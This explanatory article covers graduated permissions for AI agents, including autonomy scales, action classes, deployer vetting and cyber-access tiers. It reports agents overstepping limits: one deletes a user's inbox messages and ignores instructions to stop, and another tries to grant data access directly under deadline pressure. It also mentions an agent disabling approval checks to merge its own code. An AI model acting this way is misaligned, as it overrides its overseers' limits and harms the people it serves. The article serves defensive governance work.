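# Graduated permissions for AI agents: setting limits by task, deployer and context

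## What graduated permissions are and who sets them

Graduated permissions are rules that let an AI agent take some actions on its own, require a person's approval for others, and block the rest. The idea is older than AI agents. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the schemes that companies now apply to software back to that scale, through the car industry's levels of driving automation.

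An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, changing records or moving money. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition and point out that even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, stress different properties. The disagreement matters less for permissions, because a refund has the same effect whether or not the software that issues it meets a particular definition of an agent. Anthropic's post on trustworthy agents gives a more useful list of an agent's parts: a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), tools, and the environment it runs in. Two companies can use the same model to build agents that differ greatly in what they can damage.

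An invented example, with invented figures, illustrates the other terms. An online retailer uses an agent to handle customer complaints. The agent reads orders, drafts replies and issues refunds of about £100. Because it works inside the retailer's accounts system, it can also change a supplier's saved bank details, where a mistake costs about £10,000. A member of staff can check any action before it goes through. Each check costs £2 and catches 80% of errors.

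The agent's *capability* is what it can do, including changing bank details, whether or not anyone at the retailer thought of this. Its *permission* is what the retailer lets it do. A *permission tier* is one step on a scale from "may only read or suggest" to "may act without prior approval". The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has five steps: observe, recommend, act once a human approves, act alone within fixed bounds, and act alone while delegating bounded authority to other agents. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that puts an agent to work and configures its tools, data and oversight, here the retailer. The *operating context* is the use, data, affected people, jurisdiction and circumstances for which the deployer granted a permission, so permission to refund ordinary returns does not automatically cover a product recall.

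An agent that is told to stay within its permissions may still be able to exceed them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox and continue after she told it to stop. In a milder case, reported in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a test agent was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned a deadline, it skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. For this reason, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), prefers access controls that make a tool impossible to call over prompts that tell the agent not to call it.

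### Why one switch is not enough

If the retailer controlled the agent with a single on/off switch, either setting would be wrong for some actions. With the switch on, the agent could change a supplier's bank details as freely as it drafts an apology for a late parcel. Turning it off would mean staff had to write every apology by hand, even though a clumsy draft is easy to correct.

Leaving an agent on but having a person approve everything it does creates two problems. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes approval of every tool call as unusable in practice, and its personal assistant asks only about tools that reach outside the agent's own workspace. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who get too many prompts click "approve" by reflex.

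Yan's experiment gives an idea of how well constant approval works. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven served the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let through 94.1% of the required actions but blocked only 59.6% of the overreach. The second figure is lower partly because 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would regard as good service. Without that call, they still approved 66 of 204 overreaching requests, about a third. The invented retailer's checkers are assumed to do better, at 80%, which trained staff who look at one kind of transaction may well manage.

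Yan also had 35 participants write standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask", which leaves the decision until the action comes up, for 114 of the 140 rules. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who faced a prompt every time. The study simulated a day with no real money at stake, and Yan assigned the later recruits to the rule-writing group without randomising, so the size of that gap deserves some caution. Even so, the result suggests that a graded scheme doesn't protect people simply by having grades.

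*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 research papers and open-source systems, then examines five commercial agents. It finds that the commercial agents tend to rely on AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control those guardrails. Companies are beginning to get finer control over commercial agents. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) reports controls that could let a company stop an agent from changing data partway through a task while still letting it read data.

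A fuller example appears among IMDA's case studies. Dayos, an enterprise automation company, sorted its internal IT tickets into three tiers before it let an agent handle them:

- About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent closes without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and writes up a fix, but an engineer must sign off before anything runs.
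- The remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems, stay with people.

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates. The case is therefore evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but it provides little evidence about whether Dayos assigned tasks to the right tiers. Dayos puts "access requests" in the automated tier and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one, and that distinction must be hard to enforce.

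### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) contains the best-known scale for agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user. The paper's example is a research task about the economics of generative AI, but the table below uses an everyday errand.

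| Level | User's role | How the work divides | Booking a family train trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on request | A parent searches the timetables and has the agent fill in passenger details |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The agent compares fares while the parent picks a hotel and edits the agent's shortlist |
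| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over | The agent plans the trip and asks whether a cheaper fare is worth a 6 a.m. start |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or before a consequential step | The agent chooses trains and hotel, then stops for approval of the card payment |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch | The agent books and pays, and the parent reads the log |

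Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. The model, the tools and the computer can therefore be the same in every row of the table. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a less capable one can run alone on a simple, well-bounded job. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy.

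The retailer can therefore limit what the agent does with the supplier's bank details by removing the tool, or by keeping it and requiring approval. These options are not interchangeable. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) states that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorises it. Money sent to the wrong account is just as hard to recover if a clerk approved the account number.

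Some companies already allow agents less autonomy than they are capable of. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems at ExxonMobil, each deployed one level below its assessed capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole repair unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt downstream systems, so a human approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

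Zheng and colleagues do not treat permission as fully independent of capability, though. In their scheme, an assessment of the agent's capability first sets the maximum permission, and risk, reversibility and accountability then determine how far below that maximum to stay. They also object that Feng and colleagues offer no procedure for choosing a level. Both points seem right. A designer can let an incompetent agent run alone, but it would be foolish, and the retailer cannot work out from the five roles alone which one its staff should play.

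The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy is also in slight tension with their claim. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then with increasing help, and assigns the level at which it first reaches a required score. An agent designed to stop for approval would fail the unassisted round, and so would an agent that is bad at the job. The evaluator cannot distinguish the two from the score alone, but might be able to from logs of what the user did.

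A business that uses the scale faces two further difficulties. First, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. For the refund agent that may well be the customer, and a customer who approves his own refund provides no check, so the approver has to be someone who answers to the deployer. Second, the levels describe an agent as a whole, but the retailer may want its staff to be observers when the agent reads orders and operators when a supplier changes banks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which classifies deployed products by the five levels, therefore records separately which actions need a user's approval. Permissions that follow the task need a tier for each class of action.

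### Who can limit an agent

Four parties, including the retailer, can limit the refund agent, and each sees a different part of what it does.

The **model developer** shapes the agent's behavior before customers use it. Anthropic says it trains its Claude models on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause. It also monitors live traffic for attacks, and in its own applications it lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". But a developer that sees a request to change a supplier's account cannot know whether the supplier really changed banks. Training also restricts an agent less reliably than withholding a tool does. Anthropic says its safeguards are not a guarantee and urges customers to consider which tools, data and permissions they give the agent.

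The **deployer** knows most about what harm an error would do and who would bear it. It also holds the strongest everyday controls, because it issues the credentials and connects the tools. It has the least visibility when it buys the agent from someone else. IMDA warns that outside vendors' agents can be hard to observe and control, yet it still treats deployers as accountable for what their agents do. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, responds by confining vendors' agents to the vendors' own platforms by default. Many deployers may also lack a clear view of their own agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action. These are survey figures, so they give only a rough indication.

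The **service that the agent calls**, such as a bank or a trading platform, receives only the agent's request. According to Biometric Update, a sign-in establishes who is asking but not what that person authorised, and if the agent uses a shared administrator account, the log may not identify the person. The service can still refuse a request, and no prompt given to the agent can override that. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* gives an example from a cryptocurrency exchange, where users can cap the size of each trade and the total traded in 24 hours, and can have trading stop after a set percentage loss. The customer sets these limits and still bears any losses, but Coinbase enforces the limits on its own servers, where the agent can't change them. The retailer's bank could do something similar by holding the first payment to any newly changed account.

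A **public authority** sees the least of any single transaction and usually learns of one through a report, an inspection or a complaint, often after the money has gone. But a legislature or regulator can bind every deployer at once, including those that would not choose to be careful. Some official documents are not binding, such as IMDA's framework, which is voluntary guidance. Feng and colleagues would also have an outside body issue certificates that cap an agent's level of autonomy.

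The deployer still makes most of the choices, in order, because each depends on the one before. The retailer first sorts the agent's actions by how harmful a mistake would be and how hard it would be to undo. It then considers how much its own record and controls as a deployer should count, and writes down the operating context in which each permission holds. Next it chooses a threshold, the standard an agent must meet before it gets a permission, and works out how much evidence would show that this agent meets it. It then sets rules for moving the agent up or down a tier and for letting old permissions lapse. The retailer also needs to check all these rules for stereotypes, meaning beliefs about a category that it applies to a member without regard to the evidence about that member. Finally, it has to find out which permissions it can't grant without a public authority's approval.

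## Sorting tasks by what a mistake would cost

"Handling customer complaints" is too broad to grade, because the retailer's agent might draft an apology or change a supplier's bank details as part of it. A single grade would have to reflect either the average or the worst case, and staff couldn't use either to decide which requests to check.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a rule for how finely to split a job, called contract-first decomposition. The delegator hands over a task only if someone can check its outcome precisely, and splits the task again if the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check. "Resolve the complaint" fails this test because two people can disagree about whether a complaint is resolved, but most of its parts can be checked. The courier's scan shows whether the parcel came back, the order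 date shows whether the return was in time, and the order record shows what the customer paid.

That leaves the wording of the reply, which is a matter of judgment however finely the task is split. Tomašev and colleagues accept that subjective tasks like this need a person's feedback, and that short, low-stakes, predictable tasks may not be worth the effort of formal delegation.

### Grading a single action

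*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using generative models to build, defend and test software, lists five properties that limit how far an organisation may automate an action. It ranks reversibility first because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for agents' actions, tests for reversibility by checking whether the environment offers an operation that restores the earlier state. A draft passes because the user can discard it, but a deletion fails if the system keeps no earlier versions.

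The test can mislead when the harm happens outside the system that holds the record. The retailer can restore a supplier's old account number in seconds, so the edit passes, but a payment that went to the wrong account in the meantime may never come back. IMDA says a change is also harder to reverse once it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Dayos counts every action in its automated tier of IT tickets as reversible, including access requests. Its staff can withdraw a person's access, but that person will still know whatever they read while they had it.

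The retailer would do better to ask whether someone would notice the mistake and undo it before the damage spread. If supplier payments go out on Fridays, staff have four days to catch a wrong account number entered on Monday, but perhaps only an hour to catch one entered on Friday morning. If the bank held the first payment to any changed account, staff would have longer in both cases.

Losses are easy to underestimate when an agent repeats an action. One wrong refund costs about £100, but if the agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly pays 200 refunds over a weekend, the retailer loses about £20,000, twice the loss from a wrong bank account. A clerk could make the same mistake but would probably pay fewer refunds by Monday. The retailer therefore needs to estimate the loss from a single error and the loss from a plausible run of errors, and can limit the latter with a daily cap on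 refunds.

It also matters who is affected. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* distinguishes actions that stay within the user's own files and records from those that reach another party, an external address or a shared resource. People outside the company usually have no say in how the company sets up the agent. The retailer loses £100 if the agent wrongly pays a refund of that amount, but if the agent wrongly refuses the refund, the customer loses the money and the retailer's accounts won't show it.

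The last question is whether anyone can check the result independently of the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* rates fixed rules and formal proofs as the best checks. If the checker is itself a trained model, the paper calls for measuring how independent it is of the model that acted. If a retailer has a model review the refunds it issued, the model may misread the policy the same way both times. The courier's scan is an independent check because it doesn't involve the model.

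*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds two considerations that have less to do with the size of a loss. The first is whether there is time for review. If a decision must be made faster than a competent person could review it, a person can't approve each action. The retailer doesn't have this problem, because refunds can wait an hour. The second is whether an outsider can shape what the agent reads. This is a serious problem for the retailer, because its agent reads messages from strangers all day, and some of them want money.

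Exposure to strangers makes a mistake more likely but not more expensive. IMDA lists the factors that affect likelihood, such as the complexity of the task, separately from those that affect impact. Keeping the two separate means the retailer doesn't have to redo its cost grades whenever a vendor releases an upgrade. A better model may make fewer mistakes with bank details, but each one would still cost £10,000.

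### The Agent Reliability Profile

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard way to record such judgements. The paper is a working draft from September 2026, and its lead author is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Each Profile contains a claim about one agent that a test could prove false. Hsu and colleagues supplement this claim with checks on human reviewers, expiry rules and levels of assurance.

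The claim applies to a deployment, which includes the model version, harness, tools, credentials, environment and accountable owner. The same product poses a different risk in a test environment with read-only credentials than when it holds credentials for live systems. A vendor's test results can support a Profile but can't replace one, because the vendor doesn't know what the bank has connected the agent to.

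Four axes define the claim:

- The **autonomy tier** runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed bounds and nobody approves its actions at the time. Each tier also specifies who or what takes over when the agent can't continue.
- The **operational design domain**, a term from the certification of self-driving cars, covers the use, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. It corresponds closely to an operating context.
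- The **action class** is the kind of thing the agent does, such as drafting or moving funds.
- The **control envelope** is whatever contains the agent, including limited credentials, spending caps, approval steps and the means to roll back a change.

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of a deployment D as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where T is the tier, O the domain, A⁺ the permitted action classes, A⁻ the prohibited ones and C the control envelope. A claim that an agent is reliable covers only that combination. An agent shown to be reliable at T2 for drafting has not been shown to be reliable at T2 for payments, or at T4 for drafting.

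They propose twelve action classes:

| Class | Examples | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, search policies | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate, reconcile | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, code, memos | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate or prioritise a case | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets, customer records | Yes |
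| A6 Submit or commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | With difficulty |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, release software to live systems | No, and it amplifies risk |
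| A12 Delegate or create sub-agents | Give credentials to another agent | Amplifies the agent's reach |

Hsu and colleagues call reversibility the organising variable, but the order doesn't strictly follow it. A bounded transaction is easier to reverse than a message to a customer but ranks above it, because the ranking also depends on consequences. Two classes come last because they extend what an agent can do next. For example, an agent that can alter permissions may be able to give itself access to some of the other classes.

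In the retailer's case, a change to bank details is hard to classify. Editing a supplier's record resembles the updates to customer records that Hsu and colleagues place in A5 and mark as reversible, but it redirects money, which belongs in A9. The retailer should grade the edit by its effect, though a different company could read the same table and choose A5 in good faith. Hsu and colleagues expect arguments over boundary cases. The first trial they propose would test whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words, and the draft has no results from it yet.

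### Why a Profile lists what an agent may not do

One of the draft's two worked examples is a coding agent at tier T2, where a person approves every material action. The agent may read code, run tests, draft code and open a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code. It may not merge the proposal, release software to live systems, change the build pipeline, read secrets such as passwords, or alter access controls or branch protection, the setting that stops anyone from merging without approval.

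The prohibited list is logically redundant, because Hsu and colleagues treat the claim as false if the agent's credentials allow any class of action outside the permitted set. Yet they write that the prohibited list "carries as much of the claim as the permitted list", and their example supports this.

Without an explicit exception, permission to read the code could seem to cover the passwords and other credentials stored next to it. The ban on changing branch protection keeps the agent from switching off the approval requirement and merging its own work without human review.

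Testers can also use a list of prohibitions to design tests. They can set up a task in which merging would be the quickest way to finish, then check whether the agent attempts it and whether its credentials would have allowed it. The example's pass conditions rule out any attempted catastrophic action, so an attempt counts against the agent even if the software blocks it.

The retailer could write a similar pair of lists. The agent may read orders, draft replies and refund what the customer paid. It may not change the refund cap or send a refund to any card except the one the customer paid with. The second ban matters because the agent is allowed to issue refunds, and a fraudster would immediately try to have one sent to a different card.

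### Two decisions at ExxonMobil

Unlike Hsu and colleagues in their draft, Zheng and colleagues give the reasons behind the permissions of two deployed systems, ExxonMobil's data-repair system and its oilfield adviser. Their scheme has five levels of capability and five levels of allowed autonomy. Reviewers start at the highest autonomy that the agent's capability supports and ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they move down one level and ask again. An application that is too risky even at level 1, where a person starts every small task, goes back for redesign.

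The data-repair system has capability level 4, meaning that it can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal. ExxonMobil allows it only level 3, where it carries out the work under supervision. It was allowed to act at all partly because staff can check its output against independent data and reverse its repairs. But a bad repair can lower the data's quality without anyone noticing. Human supervision is important here because staff can't reverse an error until they notice it.

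The oilfield adviser has capability level 3 but permission only for level 2, where it recommends and people act. Engineers have no outside record to check its conclusions against, and those conclusions often depend on judgement that nobody has written down. Most actions on physical equipment are also irreversible. Both count against a higher permission level. At level 2, a failure is a bad recommendation, which an engineer has a chance to catch. The system does run automatic checks, including physics checks, but these can presumably reject an impossible answer more easily than they can confirm that a plausible diagnosis is correct.

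The same criteria therefore led to supervised action in one case and advice in the other. They don't always produce a single answer. Zheng and colleagues say that level 2 would also have been viable for the data-repair system, and that parts of the adviser's work could move up to level 3 as checks on small, reversible tasks improve.

These are the company's own cases, and every author works there. Zheng and colleagues explain clearly how reviewers can use reversibility and verifiability to decide on a permission. But they give no error rates and describe no comparison group, such as a similar system running one level higher, so readers can't tell whether the restrictions prevented any damage or merely slowed people down.

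### Harmless steps, harmful results

Grading actions one at a time can miss harm that an agent does through a series of steps that each look harmless. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one sub-agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. Together they can do something that none of them has permission to do alone. Hsu and colleagues would record the combined action in the Profile, along with the points where a control could interrupt it, and test the system as a whole. Zheng and colleagues also assess the capability of the whole system. They rate each sub-agent in the data-repair system at level 3, but the system at level 4 because it can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair.

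A single agent can produce the same problem. Suppose a stranger writes to the retailer, quotes somebody else's order number and asks it to confirm the delivery address. The agent reads the order, drafts a reply and sends it. Each step is routine, but together they give a customer's home address to a stranger.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reserves its top grade for cases where an agent completes two or more consequential actions of rising severity, such as copying data out of a system and then deleting the original. This definition misses repeated actions of the same severity, such as ten £100 refunds to the same customer, which add up to £1,000. To catch these, the retailer needs a running total of refunds for each customer.

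Errors can also pass from one step to the next without an attacker. IMDA describes an agent that invents an inventory figure, which later steps use to order far too much or too little. Looking up an inventory level would be graded low-risk on its own, but the harm from a mistake depends on how later steps use the number.

No company can grade every sequence of tool calls. An agent with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs of different tools, even before counting longer sequences. A more practical approach is to start from the few outcomes the company most wants to prevent, such as money or personal data leaving it, and put a control on the last step before each one. For example, a retailer can't foresee every route to a fraudulent refund, but it can put a control on the call to the payment system that ends every route.

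### "Read-only" and "junior operator"

The stranger's request also shows why "read-only" can be a misleading label. Hsu and colleagues mark reading as "not applicable" for reversibility, and explain in a footnote that they leave out data leaks and theft through security flaws. On their action scale alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads carries less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They partly address this with a separate entry for the sensitivity of the data an agent can access, which they say can materially raise the risk of a read-only agent.

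That entry deserves more prominence than a supplement to the scale, because a leak is among the hardest mistakes to reverse. The recipient can't be made to forget. Tomašev and colleagues count the sensitivity of the information a task requires as a characteristic of the task itself. IMDA adds that the risk grows if an agent's memory keeps sensitive data from one session to the next. A sensible limit for the retailer would let the agent open only the orders of the customer whose complaint it is handling, after a check that the person writing is that customer. The retailer should also grade the agent's reading access together with its ways of sending information out, because an agent that can read every order but can send nothing outside the company is much less dangerous than one that also answers email.

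Job titles can also hide gaps in an agent's abilities. Zheng and colleagues call an agent at capability level 3 a "Junior Operator", one at level 4 a "Sr. Operator" and one at level 5 a "Plant Manager". They report that the titles work well for communication, though the titles may need adjusting. People understand them quickly because they know roughly what a junior employee can do, but that knowledge comes from human employees, whose abilities tend to come in familiar combinations. A clerk who handles refunds well will often also notice that an email about new bank details looks suspicious, while an agent that handles refunds perfectly may miss such emails every time.

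A title also groups tasks in which mistakes have very different costs. Issuing a refund and updating a supplier's record are both ordinary clerical work, but a mistake in the second costs a hundred times as much. Zheng and colleagues reduce this danger by using titles to describe capability and setting permissions separately. However, a busy manager who hears that the new software is a "senior operator" may confuse the two.

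### Grades for the refund agent

The table below applies these criteria to the retailer's four actions. The last column gives the highest permission tier worth considering, before the retailer looks at any evidence about this particular agent.

| Action | Profile class | Cost of a mistake, and who bears it | Can the retailer undo it? | Independent check | Highest tier to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
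| Read an order | A1 | A privacy loss for one customer, or for many if the agent reads in bulk | Not once an outsider has the data | Access log, compared with open complaints | Act alone, on open complaints only |
| Draft a reply | A3 | A few minutes of staff time | Yes | Order record for the facts, none for the tone | Recommend; staff send the reply |
| Issue a refund | A9 | About £100, to the retailer if wrongly paid or the customer if wrongly refused | It can pay a refused refund later but may not recover one it has paid | Order record and courier's scan | Act alone under a daily cap |
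| Change a supplier's bank details | A5 in form, A9 in effect | About £10,000, to the retailer or the supplier | Only until the next payment | Call to the supplier on a number already on file | Act after approval, if the agent needs the tool at all |

Refunds and bank details both fall in A9, and if reversibility were the only test, a person would have to approve every refund. The retailer can consider giving the agent more freedom with refunds because each loss is small, a cap limits the total, and the courier's scan provides an easy check. Checking new bank details requires someone to make a phone call, so a person is involved anyway.

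Filling in the table also shows a fifth action that is easy to overlook, which is sending a reply. Drafting one is harmless because a member of staff sends it. If the retailer later lets the agent send its own replies, the action moves from A3 to A7, and a wrong promise or a leaked address reaches the customer before anyone on staff has read it.

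## Deciding how much the deployer should count

These tiers assume a retailer that runs its agent well. A badly run retailer may have to keep the same agent at a lower tier, because the damage from a mistake depends partly on the people and systems around the agent.

A deployer that can monitor an agent and stop or undo its actions can catch an accident before the damage spreads. Trained staff matter too, because an alert doesn't help if nobody on the weekend shift knows how to respond.

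A deployer's ability to cover losses matters when someone else would otherwise bear them. For example, if an agent sends a supplier's payment to a thief, the retailer can pay the supplier again only if it is solvent. Verifying the deployer's identity and purpose matters most when the deployer might intend harm, because even a fraudster may monitor its agents very well. Past conduct is some evidence of how the deployer will behave, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself.

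| Quality | Evidence for it | How a deployer could fake it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and rollback | A dated drill in which staff found a planted error and reversed it | Warn the staff first, or run the drill on a system unlike the live one | The company changes its payment provider or its agent |
| Trained staff | Certificates, scores from exercises | List people who never review the agent's work | Staff leave or lose practice |
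| Ability to pay | Insurance, audited accounts, money held by a third party | Buy a policy that excludes AI errors, or run the agent through a company with no assets | The policy lapses, or other claims use it up |
| Identity and purpose | Company registration, government ID, a description of the work | Alter documents, use a front company, lie about the purpose | Someone buys the company or steals its login |
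| Past conduct | Incident logs, references, regulators' findings | Hide incidents, or start again under a new name | New managers arrive, or the work gets harder |

OpenAI lists expired, altered and mismatched documents among the usual reasons identity verification fails. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* explains how the company vets security professionals. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

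A good record can mislead even when every entry in it is true. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. One operator can also create many identities to manipulate ratings, and a client can report false failures to damage a competitor. Their examples are about agents, but companies can do all of this too. A retailer whose agent has correctly paid 10,000 refunds of £5 has shown little about how it would handle refunds of £500.

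Staff can lose skills because the agent works well. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who handle only the rare, difficult cases lose the practice they need for them, and suggest occasionally giving people work an agent could have done.

### Three ways to vet a deployer

Checking the deployer's identity takes the least effort. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest access tier within two days. An identity check deters people who need to stay anonymous and gives a victim someone to pursue. But passing one is almost no evidence of competence, since a properly registered company with an honest director may still not know how to stop its agent.

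Verification can also go wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It called the fault its own error and invited people it had emailed about it to reapply. Anyone else who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not override or explain the result. This is hard on freelance researchers whose work depends on access.

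Checking the deployer's controls more directly tests what prevents harm. For example, an assessor can plant a wrong refund and measure how long staff take to find it. Such checks cost more, especially for small organisations relative to their size, because a drill takes about as long at a corner shop as at a national chain. A signed statement that the controls exist is cheaper, but the assessor must then rely on the deployer's word.

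Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a "luxury good", with poorer users relying on agents whose work nobody has verified. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and mandatory checks on tasks such as financial transactions, so that nobody can skip the checks to save money. Their concern supports making controls cheaper for small deployers rather than waiving them. For example, a vendor could build a refund delay into its product so that every shop using it has one.

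Making the deployer pay for harm avoids the need to inspect everything in advance. A deployer that bears the cost of errors has a reason to prevent them. Tomašev and colleagues propose a bond that works as follows:

1. Before starting, whoever takes on the task deposits money in escrow.
2. The task counts as successful unless the party that delegated it objects within a set period and deposits a matching sum.
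3. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides what happens to the deposit.

An error discovered after that period affects only the worker's reputation. The bond protects only the party that delegated the task, so a customer whose address leaks has no claim on it. A £10,000 bond would be trivial for a national chain but might be a month's profit for a small shop. A rich company may also find it cheaper to pay for occasional harm than to prevent it. Insurance spreads the cost, but an insurer needs to know about the deployer's controls to set a sensible premium, so somebody still has to inspect them.

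Only a public authority can issue an operator's licence, but a vendor or a bank could combine checks on a deployer's identity, controls and ability to pay for losses. Identity should count most where the main danger is deliberate misuse, and controls where it is accidents. Ability to pay should count where outsiders would otherwise bear the loss. The refund agent is mainly an accident risk, so its deployer's controls should count most. Company size is a poor and sometimes unfair substitute for evidence about any of the three.

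### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet cyber defenders

Two developers already give different customers different permissions for the same model in cybersecurity, where the ability to find weaknesses can help attackers or defenders.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public. It can look for software vulnerabilities, but its safeguards redirect some requests to Anthropic's Opus models, including those for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness). Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, the model scored 55.8% as Fable and 60.9% as Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes their successors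 as, again, a single model under two names.

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, reduces refusals for approved users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across leading models.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity check; organisations also state that they use multi-factor login and replace access keys weekly |
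| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of relevant work, background checks, company-controlled devices, network controls |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Further security controls, proof of authority to test such systems, review with the US government |
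| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work | Review; individuals also need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialist cyber models, and fewer refusals on general models, including GPT-6 Astra | Separate approval, stronger verification, access controls |

A user's access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, depends on both the user and their employer. According to OpenAI, someone with Blue access normally gets Astra's standard safeguards but can get fewer refusals inside a workspace that has Red approval. The later GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, requires both Red and a further approval.

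Anthropic publishes more specific criteria. A security firm that wants Red Team Access must provide one form of proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. This option helps established small firms but not new ones. Both companies also offer some financial help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure, but does not promise that they will qualify. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for open-source security.

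Some of Anthropic's conditions don't depend on trust. Its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until its access-key settings comply, and cuts off every workspace if an organisation exceeds its user limit. But Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it does background checks. Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain data to look for misuse, so vetting continues after approval.

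Neither company fully explains how it decides. OpenAI lists identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, but gives no weights or passing score. Anthropic says that meeting its published criteria doesn't guarantee approval, and it keeps sole discretion to withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In June 2026, about 200 groups had access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic declined to name the 150 it had just added, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Outsiders can therefore do little to check whether similar applicants get similar treatment. That matters commercially because, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), these decisions help determine which defenders get the most advanced tools.

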